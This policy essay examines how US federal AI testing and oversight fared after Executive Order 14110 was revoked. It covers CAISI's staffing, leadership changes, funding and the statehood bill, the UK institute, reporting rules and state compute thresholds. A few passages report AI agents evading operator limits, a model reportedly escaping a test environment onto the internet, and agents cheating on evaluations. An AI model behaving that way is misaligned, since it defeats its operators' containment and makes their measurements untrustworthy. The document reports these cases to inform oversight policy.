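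That guidance, NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), is some of the better evidence that safety work continued under names that avoid the word. CAISSI wrote it with the NSA and CISA. It covers incidents in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets around its operator's limits. That subject would easily have fitted AISI's original mission. The ten practices, all voluntary, include watching for such behaviour, shutting it down, checking containment before restarting the agent and notifying the government.

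The international network changed in much the same way. The US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network was later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, and has since published a list of practices and open questions on measuring AI systems. The new name suits both an American government that dislikes the word "safety" and scientists who want to keep comparing methods. It is harder to tell whether the members still share sensitive results as readily as before.

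### Towards the White House

The centre's move towards the White House began before the June 2026 order. According to CNA, which relayed The Information's report of 12 October, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to co-manage the centre about six months earlier: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. This would put the invitation in about April, the month before the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under the October plan, the three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official put this down to problems coordinating with Commerce.

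The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in November describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources and leave it unclear whether anyone had changed jobs by then. The centre still formally belonged to NIST, whose head was also its acting director.

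Critics quoted in the story fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could happen, because a testing team that reports to the president's advisers may get a quick hearing when it finds something alarming but struggle to publish a result that contradicts what the president has just announced.

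The move could also affect what a later government inherits. Technical staff at NIST usually stay when the presidency changes hands, whereas many White House staff leave. If the centre's senior people join the president's own team, the centre could lose more of its capacity when he leaves office.

### Britain's renamed institute

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The Labour government had been in office since the previous July, so this was not a governance reversal like the American one. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Lutnick's changes to the American centre four months later similarly narrowed its work.

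The British institute has far more money, about $80 million a year judging by the Associated Press's comparison with CAISSI. It grew out of a taskforce that the previous Conservative government launched in 2023 with an initial £100 million, so Britain was already spending heavily before the renaming. Trump's reversal therefore cannot explain the difference in funding between the two bodies.

The institute also continued to publish. Before the renaming, it had released Inspect, a free software package for testing AI models, and taken part in the joint tests with AISI. In December 2025 it published a report on trends in the abilities of advanced models. The British institute and CAISI also kept working together after both had dropped "safety" from their names. NIST's news list includes an item on their joint work from about the summer of 2026, judging by its place in the list. It is less clear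 how the British institute's staff changed over the same period.

### A test for a working residue

Since names reveal so little, a better test of whether an institution still works is to ask five questions about it:

1. **Money:** does its budget cover the work it now has to do?
2. **People:** does it have the specialists it needs and a settled leadership?
3. **Access to models:** do developers let it test models before release?
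4. **Freedom to publish:** can it release a finding that embarrasses a company or the government?
5. **Legal protection:** would the legislature have to act before anyone could close it?

Three favourable answers out of five should not count as a pass, because each question matters for a different reason. A body without access to models cannot test them before release, however much money it has. One that has money, people and access but cannot publish may still be useful to ministers, although the public and other researchers will learn little from it. Legal protection does not affect this year's tests, but testing may depend on it after the next election.

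| | US centre, late 2024 | US centre, November 2026 | UK institute, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $10 million for a new office | $10 million for a larger job | About $80 million |
| People | A permanent director and a new team | Departures and an acting director | Unclear |
| Access to models | Two developers | Five developers, as of the summer | Joint work with CAISI; wider access unclear |
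| Freedom to publish | Published joint test results | Publishes guidance, but reports on models have stopped | Still publishing in late 2025 |
| Legal protection | No statute | No statute | No statute |

On this test, the American centre has gained access to models, but it has fewer staff and publishes less, and its legal status has not changed. Its budget is the same in dollars but has to cover more work. The British institute is much better funded but no better protected, because it is part of a government department and ministers could close it without an act of Parliament.

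### Did the core functions continue?

On the centre's first day as CAISI, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The group wanted the government to keep testing AI, and had a reason to describe the renaming in a way the administration would like. Still, Carson was largely right about the following year. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models, published work on the statistics of AI testing and agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support the evaluation of AI that the government buys. TRAINS also expanded during that year.

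The opposing view is that the centre formally keeps its functions but has lost much of its ability to carry them out. CAISI has no permanent head, has stopped releasing reports on how models perform and may soon lose three senior officials to the White House. Lau and colleagues report that when Trump brought back voluntary pre-release testing in June 2026, his order made the Treasury, the NSA and CISA responsible for developing the classified benchmarks. That did not necessarily take work away from CAISI, though, because its mission assigns it unclassified evaluations.

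Both views are partly right, but the evidence for continuity comes mostly from before June 2026 and the evidence for decline mostly from April 2026 onwards. If the January 2025 reversal had emptied the centre directly, the damage would probably have shown sooner. It became most visible when the White House had become more interested in testing and wanted closer control of it.

The reversal could still have contributed. An office with a statute, more money and a settled director might have been better able to resist White House influence. But AISI already lacked a statute and a large budget under Biden, so anyone comparing CAISI with an imagined, well-protected AISI would wrongly attribute to the reversal weaknesses that predated it.

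The surviving functions are also hard to call a residue, because the Trump administration gave the centre new work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 included collaboration between the centre and leading American developers. Some of what looks like a continuation of Biden's policy was therefore Trump's policy, carried out by an existing office. The new administration inherited the office, its methods and its contacts with companies, so it did not have to start again.

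### The bill to put the centre into law

Congress has come close to giving the centre legal protection. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the centre by statute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. It would also rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the abbreviation CAISI.

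An authorisation only permits spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers. In July Kratsios told the committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", but did not endorse a particular sum.

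A statute would make the centre harder to abolish, and Lewis's figures on agencies created by statute suggest that this protection can be substantial. But a statute alone would not give the centre a good director or the freedom to publish, and Congress could pass the bill and still leave the budget at $10 million.

The bill had not reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte said then that he might combine it with other AI bills for a vote in December. Combining them could help the centre become law along with more popular measures, but could also tie it to his much more contentious proposal to override many state laws on AI development for three years.

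Time is also short, because when the present Congress ends in early January 2027, any bill that has not passed will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Obernolte would then be in the minority in a Democratic House. The parties are not far apart on this bill, though. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported his $100 million amendment.

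## How fast is expertise lost, and what does rebuilding it take?

A statute could secure the centre's existence, but its capabilities depend on who works there. There is no known regular public count of its staff, so anyone tracing its losses has to rely on announcements and press reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* comes closest to a headcount, reporting in the summer of 2026 that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the centre.

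### Five hundred announced, 73 dismissed

The first losses were senior leaders. According to Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, left at the start of 2025 to head the American National Standards Institute. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that Elizabeth Kelly left AISI in early February, about two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's order. The Commerce Department had named her director and Elham Tabassi chief technology officer when AISI began (*U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*).

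For a while it looked as though most of the staff would follow. On 19 February, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that NIST planned to dismiss up to about 500 employees still on probation. Lawfare, an online journal on law and national security, puts the number at 497. NIST had about 3,400 employees. Federal probation typically lasts a year, so cutting probationers hits the newest offices hardest, and Meyer writes that most of AISI's employees were on probation. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) said the cuts meant the institute was "gutted".

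The cuts that followed were much smaller. On 3 March NIST dismissed 73 probationary employees, about 15% of the planned number and 2% of the agency's staff, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices handling the CHIPS Act, which subsidises semiconductor factories, and none of the 73 were technical staff. AISI therefore lost at most 31 people in this round, and no testers if Axios' sources were right. AISI's actual losses are not public.

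It is also unclear why the number shrank. A federal court in California had recently ruled that the government's personnel office could not order agencies to fire people. But Route Fifty's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees, including CHIPS staff* (2025) quotes an affected employee who thought NIST was ignoring the ruling.

The centre was evaluating DeepSeek's models later in 2025, which would be hard to explain if events had matched the February reports and left it with almost no capacity that spring.

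An agency can lose staff over a threatened cut even if the cut never happens, because employees who expect to lose their jobs start looking for others. Axios noted that science and technology staff might not be keen to return to government when private employers wanted their skills. It is unknown how many people resigned from AISI in 2025, and as late as November 2026 ABC News reported only that the centre had "experienced departures".

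The losses are clearer at CISA, one of the three agencies that Trump's June 2026 order made responsible for classified benchmarks. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that the administration cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. The government's capacity to test models could therefore have shrunk even if every tester at NIST had stayed.

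### Two directors gone by July

Kelly had no publicly known permanent successor until April 2026. NIST (2026) listed the centre's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, to introduce its work at a briefing that March. Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, became director in April but held the post for only days.

Accounts of his exit differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, writes that the Commerce Department chose Chris Fall while Burns was still going through onboarding. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to move in a different direction. (The story carries a note that it had previously said Burns would leave CAISI.)

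MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, says Burns had to resign as director after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer also reports that the White House removed him, four days into the job, and attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of the company. ABC News says only that he was hired and then fired within days.

"Replaced during onboarding" and "removed after four days" could describe the same week, since a new official can start work before onboarding is complete. The disagreement over the reason is harder to settle. Commerce did not mention Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to allow unrestricted use of its technology.

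Before becoming CAISI director, Chris Fall had headed the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). On 20 July, three months after he took over, the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning.

Axios' *Scoop* called the departure abrupt, but a Commerce official told the outlet that the appointment had always been temporary. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the administration did not disclose the reason for the resignation. Representative Ro Khanna wrote to Lutnick, citing press reports that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall, and asked for the justification. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published the letter in August.

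The department's statement in April counts somewhat against the claim that the post was temporary. Its spokesman told Mitchell that Fall would "serve as the next Director" and did not call him acting or interim. But this does not show that anyone pushed him out, since officials may have privately agreed on a short term.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting director. NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its head two weeks earlier. Commerce expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. Sixteen weeks later, ABC News reported that the post was still vacant.

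A change of director can make testing specialists harder to recruit, even though it does not by itself remove any testing skill. A specialist thinking of leaving a company for the centre would want to know who will be in charge in six months. Burns's case may also have discouraged people with his background. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and if having worked for one of them can lose a candidate the job, the government has fewer experienced people to choose from.

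### Where the leavers went

Experts who leave an agency can still be useful to the public. Kelly joined Anthropic, and Tabassi went to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Locascio's new employer coordinates the private standards system that NIST works with. All three can still advise officials, and Kelly is likely to see more of how a company builds its models than she could from outside. But an Anthropic employee can't carry out an independent government test of Anthropic's models.

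At least one senior specialist stayed through the revocation, the first renaming and two changes of director. Paul Christiano, who had led work at OpenAI on making models behave as their developers intend, joined AISI in 2024 as head of AI safety. Transformer reports that he still held that position in the summer of 2026, and that many people considered the centre's technical staff among the strongest in Washington.

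Transformer also offers some evidence that the British institute now gets more done. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic released with their latest models listed several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Staff numbers may explain the difference, but CAISI might also have reported problems privately, or the companies might have chosen not to credit it.

Under the October plan, three senior officials were due to leave the centre for the White House, where they would report to two people, one of them National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. After the November elections, the administration replaced Cairncross with Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. Cairncross had implemented the June order on model testing, so his departure removed some experience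 of the new arrangement only months after it began.

### What the files leave out

When testers leave, their reports, code and manuals remain, but some of what they knew was never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, someone who rides a bicycle well usually can't explain how they keep their balance, and a written explanation wouldn't help a beginner much.

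Suppose a new tester follows the manual and records that a model scored 20% on a test of hacking skill. An experienced tester reads the model's attempts, notices that it kept running out of time just before finishing, extends the limit and gets 55%. The manual could include a check of the time limit, but it can't list every way a test might make a capable model look weak.

The US nuclear weapons programme stopped making a classified material called Fogbank, then needed it again in the 2000s to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that few records of the process existed and that almost all the staff with the expertise had retired or left. Engineers recreated the process, but the product was not right. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported the same year that the modern method removed an impurity the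 material needed, and that the original makers had not known it mattered. The engineers eventually succeeded, but the recovery was costly and took years.

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist C. Lanier Benkard measured how quickly an organisation can lose experience by studying the labour Lockheed needed to build each of its 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners. A factory normally needs fewer hours per aircraft as its workers gain practice. Lockheed's hours fell at first but rose again after it cut production in the mid-1970s, which suggests that it had lost some of its earlier experience.

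Benkard's estimates imply that Lockheed kept about 61% of its experience from one year to the next. Without new production, about 37% would remain after two years and 23% after three. Economists call this loss organisational forgetting, and it includes both what individuals forget and what is lost when workers leave or change jobs.

Nobody has measured a similar rate for AI testing, and there are good reasons not to apply Lockheed's. Building an airliner involves thousands of manual tasks, whereas much of a tester's work is saved as code that a successor can rerun. The US centre also never stopped testing, so the staff who stayed kept in practice. But Lockheed kept building during those years too, and the hours needed to build each aircraft still rose when production slowed.

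### Agencies that moved or closed

Three older cases show what happens when a government damages an expert body and then wants the work done again.

In 2019 the Trump administration decided to move the headquarters of the Bureau of Land Management from Washington to Grand Junction, Colorado, and other western offices. GAO's *Bureau of Land Management* (2021) found that of the 176 employees told to relocate, 41 agreed and 135 declined or left. Vacancies at headquarters rose from 121 in July 2019 to 326 in March 2020.

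In September 2021, the Biden administration announced that the headquarters would return to Washington and that Grand Junction would remain as a western office. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a governance reversal followed by a return. The administration could order the headquarters back, but most of the 135 had by then retired or found other work, and they had no obligation to return.

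The Agriculture Department moved two research agencies from Washington to the Kansas City area in 2019. The Economic Research Service studies food and farming, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture funds research by others. That July, by the department's count, 145 of the 395 employees it had told to move had agreed to go. In *Agency Relocations* (2022), GAO found that after the move the Economic Research Service published fewer major reports and the institute took longer to process grants.

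By September 2021 both agencies had largely recovered their previous size, but most of their employees were new and had less experience at the agencies than the people they replaced. GAO described the fall in productivity as temporary. The agencies regained much of their output before they could have regained their old level of experience, which is some evidence against the most pessimistic view of losing experienced staff.

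The Office of Technology Assessment had advised Congress on science and technology since the 1970s. A new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995, when it had about 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year. Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the office, so it still exists in law. Its roughly 750 reports also survive. Democrats controlled both chambers from 2007 to 2011 but did not restart it, and a House proposal to revive it with $6 million failed in 2019.

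GAO later took on some of the old office's work. At Congress's request, it completed a trial technology assessment in 2002 on the use of biometrics at the border. In 2019, 24 years after the old office closed, GAO set up a dedicated science and technology team with 49 staff and plans for up to 140, about as many as the old office had. By then most of the office's former analysts had probably retired or settled into other careers.

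GAO's work also weakened the case for a revival. The National Academy of Public Administration, which reviewed the question at Congress's request, recommended in 2019 that Congress expand GAO's and the Congressional Research Service's capacity instead of restarting the old office. Support that might once have kept the office open was not enough to reopen it, which looks like hysteresis. But this was partly because Congress had found another way to get the work done, so the survival of the 1972 law is weak evidence of how much expertise Congress has lost.

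### Headcount and experience

In the Agriculture Department case, headcount recovered within about two years, but experience did not. The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose a team of 20 testers has an average of six years' experience. If 15 testers with average experience leave and the agency immediately replaces them with people who have none, the team's average falls to 1.5 years. If nobody else leaves, the average will take four and a half years to return to six.

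Hiring people who learned the work elsewhere would shorten the rebuilding time, and further departures would lengthen it. Years of service are only a rough measure of skill, since someone who has run the same test for six years may know less than someone who has spent two years designing new ones. The five who stayed are especially important because only they can teach newcomers what the manual omits.

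A slow return of experience can become hysteresis if good candidates now see the job as insecure and the old pay no longer attracts them. To tell whether this has happened at the US testing centre, an observer would need to know how many new testers it hires and how long they stay, but neither figure is public.

### Skills that age when nobody leaves

Even if AISI had kept all its staff from late 2024, they would have had to keep learning. Much of a tester's skill is specific to particular kinds of system, and these change quickly. ABC News notes that companies now deploy many models as AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. A tester who is good at judging written answers does not necessarily know how to judge a long series of actions or contain a system that takes them.

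Containment has already proved difficult. According to Khanna's letter, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, got out of a test environment and onto the open internet in August 2026. Testers hardly needed to plan for this with chatbots that had no tools, but testing an agent in a weak environment can itself cause an incident.

Old tests lose value too. Once nearly every new model answers almost all the questions correctly, a test no longer shows which model is more capable. An agent may also get the answers without doing the task, for example by looking them up online, and its score then reflects a flaw in the test. The centre's research blog, on its NIST page, has a post about such cheating in agent evaluations. Catching it takes judgement that testers can acquire only by watching recent models work.

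The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that competition leads companies to keep much of what they know about advanced AI secret. Access to their models is therefore also a form of training, and a government team that loses it falls behind even if its staff, budget and computers are unchanged. The US centre gained access to more developers while its leadership was least stable, which may have offset some of the expertise lost through departures.

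Losing expertise can also be less serious when the knowledge goes out of date quickly. In land management, a specialist may have decades of knowledge about a particular area that a new recruit can't quickly replace. In AI testing, some of what an expert knew in 2023 is already out of date. A researcher who joined from a leading company in 2026 might be more useful on the first day than a former tester returning after two years in an unrelated job. If the government can hire such researchers, it could rebuild part of its expertise faster than the years of service lost would suggest.

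### What rebuilding takes

The government's hiring rules make it harder to rebuild expertise. For one research scientist post at CAISI, NIST required American citizenship and an application through the government's jobs website. Résumés were limited to two pages, and reviewers would ignore anything beyond that. The citizenship requirement is understandable for work close to national security, but it excludes many of the world's AI researchers.

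In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, the centre invited experts to help through routes that included guest researcher arrangements as well as federal jobs. Guests can bring current skills without giving up a career elsewhere. They also take some of what they learn with them when they leave, so the centre would still need permanent staff to maintain its methods.

The centre's funding affects the jobs it can offer. Transformer estimates its 2026 funding at about $15 million, which combines the regular budget with half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. A two-year loan can pay for computers or a short project, but it is a poor basis for offering long-term jobs.

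The US government has hired AI specialists quickly before. Lawfare reports that Biden's government-wide recruitment drive had brought in 250 by October 2024, and that officials planned to hire more than 500 AI and technology experts between September 2024 and September 2025. But many of those recruits would still have been on probation when Trump took office, as most of AISI's staff were, and so easier to dismiss. If a future government rebuilds the testing centre quickly, its new testers will be in a similar position for their first year or so.

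## Which reporting duties and standards outlived the order that promoted them?

It is easier to track what happened to Executive Order 14110's provisions than what happened to the people who carried them out. Reporting duties and definitions are written down, so it is usually possible to look up whether they still apply, whereas an agency can lose staff without anyone outside noticing.

Biden's order covered far more than testing. Its text in the Federal Register sets out eight principles, on subjects from workers' rights to international cooperation, and gives agencies a long list of tasks with deadlines. Most of the early deadlines had passed when Trump revoked the order, 448 days after Biden issued it. NIST, for instance, had 270 days to write a guide to generative AI as a companion to its risk management framework. It published the guide in July 2024, and revoking the order could not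 undo that work.

The provisions most relevant to AI companies and to the government's own use of AI met different fates:

| Element | Legal text | Fate by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports on large training runs and computing clusters | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(a) | Ended |
| Quarterly version of those reports | Proposed Commerce rule, 15 CFR Part 702 | Never took effect |
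| Chief AI officers in federal agencies | Memo M-24-10, then M-25-21, section 3(a) | Kept in altered form |
| Safeguards for risky government uses of AI | Memo M-24-10, then M-25-21, section 4 | Kept in altered form |
| Threshold of 10^26 computing operations | Executive Order 14110, section 4.2(b) | Adopted by states |
| Yearly inventories of government AI uses | Public Law 117-263, section 7225 | Never depended on the order |
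| NIST's risk management framework | 15 U.S.C. 278h-1 | Never depended on the order |
| Definition of artificial intelligence | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Never depended on the order |

### The reports that stopped

Biden told the Commerce Department to make companies report when they were training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a large general-purpose model that was good at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that could easily be modified to be good at them. Companies had to describe how they protected the training run, who held the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and how the model had performed in red-team tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

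The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security used it to send the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, 88 days after the order, according to the proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

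A single survey soon goes out of date, so in September 2024 the bureau proposed that companies report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months. A company that no longer met the conditions would have to keep filing until it had sent seven reports confirming that nothing had changed. The comment period closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office 101 days later.

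The rule was still a proposal when the order was revoked, so it bound nobody, and the new administration could end the policy simply by not finalizing it. A final rule would have outlasted the revocation.

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) shows the proposal still listed at the "final rule stage" that September, eight months after the revocation. This more likely reflected a delay in updating the agenda than a plan to proceed, because the rule's stated purpose was to carry out the revoked order. A later summary of Commerce's plans, Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, lists the proposal as neither pending nor withdrawn. But the summary covers only rules that affect international trade, so the omission proves little.

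A later government could probably restart the reports fairly quickly, provided Congress keeps the relevant part of the Defense Production Act in force. It would have a drafted rule, public comments and the example of a survey that took less than three months to send. If so, the worst result would be a slow recovery.

The legal basis is a bigger doubt. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for supply and production crises and that it did not authorise parts of Biden's order. Commerce answered in the proposed rule that weapons makers and cyber defence firms were coming to rely on these models, so the government had to know how safe and available they were. The order ended without a lawsuit to settle the question, so a president who revived the reports could face one.

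The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, but describes the oversight set up by the new order as voluntary.

### How agencies must govern their own AI

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, tells federal agencies how to manage the AI they use themselves. Its Biden-era memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), outlived the order by about ten weeks. OMB replaced it on 3 April 2025 with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025).

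| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | Designate one within 60 days | "Retain or designate" one within 60 days |
| Inventory of AI uses | Required, with risky uses identified | Required at least once a year |
| Uses that need safeguards | "Safety-impacting" or "rights-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
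| If a use falls short | Stop using it | Stop using it, though small pilots are exempt |

Chief AI officers are the clearest example of a requirement that outlived the order. M-24-10 told agencies to appoint them because Executive Order 14110 required it, and no statute did. The new memo let agencies "retain" the officers they already had, but OMB changed the job. The officers are now supposed to champion AI within their agencies and help remove obstacles to its use. They must also track high-impact uses and their risks. This is a mild case of conversion, because Biden's memo had also asked agencies to promote innovation.

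The inventories also outlasted Biden's order, but they began before it. In December 2020, Trump's Executive Order 13960 told agencies to list their AI uses, and Congress put the duty into law two years later. Biden's memo built on that duty by requiring agencies to mark which of the listed uses affected people's safety or rights, according to *OMB Requirements for AI Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health technology association. Both memos exempted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventory.

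Statute also required OMB to issue a new memo, and M-25-21 cites the AI in Government Act of 2020 as the source of that requirement. OMB could rewrite Biden's guidance, but it could not cancel it without replacing it. Under the same act, agencies must publish plans for complying with the memo every two years until 2036, whoever is president.

The safeguards did less well than the table suggests. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that agencies had to stop using any AI that did not comply by 1 December 2024. The new memo arrived four months after that date and gave agencies another 365 days, so a safeguard that was once due in December 2024 was now due sixteen months later. M-25-21 still requires agencies to test high-impact AI before using it and to assess its likely effects. But it dropped M-24-10's separate duty to look for algorithmic discrimination and reduce it. (An assessment must still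 describe any data about legally protected groups, where that applies.)

Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* describes the new guidance as similar to the old. That is a fair comparison of the texts but weaker evidence about practice, because agencies spent a year with no deadline to meet and neither memo shows how many ever complied.

### A number that moved to the states

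Biden's order identified powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them, because the criterion had to work before anyone could test them. Until the Commerce Department set more refined conditions, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", which are single steps of arithmetic.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters, or weights, for each token (a word or part of a word) in its training text. A model with 1 trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would therefore need

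6 × (1 × 10^12) × (1.7 × 10^13) ≈ 1.0 × 10^26 operations,

which puts it just over the line. The order's threshold for computing clusters was 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of that size would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or under twelve days, if it ran at full capacity, which real clusters do not. Computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins.

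California adopted this threshold in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers of these models must publish a report with each new release and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same threshold and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 also combines the threshold with a duty to disclose.

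The match with Biden's order is unlikely to be a coincidence. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the riskiest general-purpose models ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, so the American figure was not the only possible choice. California also repeats the order's unusual phrase about integer or floating-point operations. Both texts mention weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape human control, but this is weaker evidence because AI researchers had worried about all of these before either text was written.

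The states did not copy all of Biden's order. California's SB 53 leaves out the order's second, lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological data. The federal reports were confidential and covered training runs that had not yet started, whereas most of what California requires is public and is due when a model is released. So the public learns more than it did under Biden, but the federal government no longer gets advance notice of training runs.

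A threshold in a state statute is also harder to update than one in the federal order. Biden told Commerce to update the order's technical conditions regularly, and it had begun to do so. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) describes a proposal to raise the connection speed in the condition for clusters from 100 gigabits per second to 300. A statutory threshold stays the same until legislators change it. Meanwhile, cheaper chips bring more companies over it each year, and better training methods may allow a dangerous model to stay under it. SB 53 directs a state department to recommend updates every year, but the legislature can ignore them.

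### Would the states have acted anyway?

States were passing AI bills before Trump revoked Biden's order, so the state laws were probably not just a reply to the revocation. Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024. That August, California's legislature passed an earlier frontier AI bill, SB 1047, which already used 10^26 operations as a threshold. Newsom vetoed it in September, before the presidential election and while Biden's order was still in force.

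Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the revocation came between the two decisions. But SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely and exposed them to lawsuits over serious harm, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Newsom might therefore have signed SB 53 under any president.

State legislators tend to say they are regulating AI because Congress has not. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, gave this reason. Congress had not acted under either Biden or Trump. Under Fiefia's bill, AI companies would have to make their safety protocols public and report incidents, and whistleblowers on their staff would get legal protection. He withdrew it earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it.

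The revocation may still have affected how much the states required of developers. If large developers had been filing quarterly reports with Commerce, a state could have relied on those for some purposes. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting, so its drafters had considered this possibility. New York and Illinois are harder to judge because neither has a vetoed 2024 bill to compare with its later law.

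Biden's order probably explains the threshold in California's law, but mostly not the state's decision to legislate. California already wanted a frontier AI law before the reversal, and it used a definition that already existed.

### Attempts to override the state laws

The federal government has tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute preempts, or overrides, conflicting state law, but a president cannot do this by executive order.

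Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that a 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove on 1 July. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some of the money in a federal broadband programme.

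In that order, Trump told the head of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws (White House, 2025). The earlier federal reporting duty had lapsed in January, and less than a year later the same administration was considering a new one as a way to get rid of the states' versions. If the commission adopted such a standard, federal reporting would return because of the reversal, in a form meant to limit disclosure elsewhere.

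Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission voted in July 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicted with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law.

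Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI act without losing in court. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had both challenged the act, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, before any judge had ruled. The replacement relies on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits don't fully explain the change, because Colorado had already postponed the original act in 2025 while its legislators argued over how to change it.

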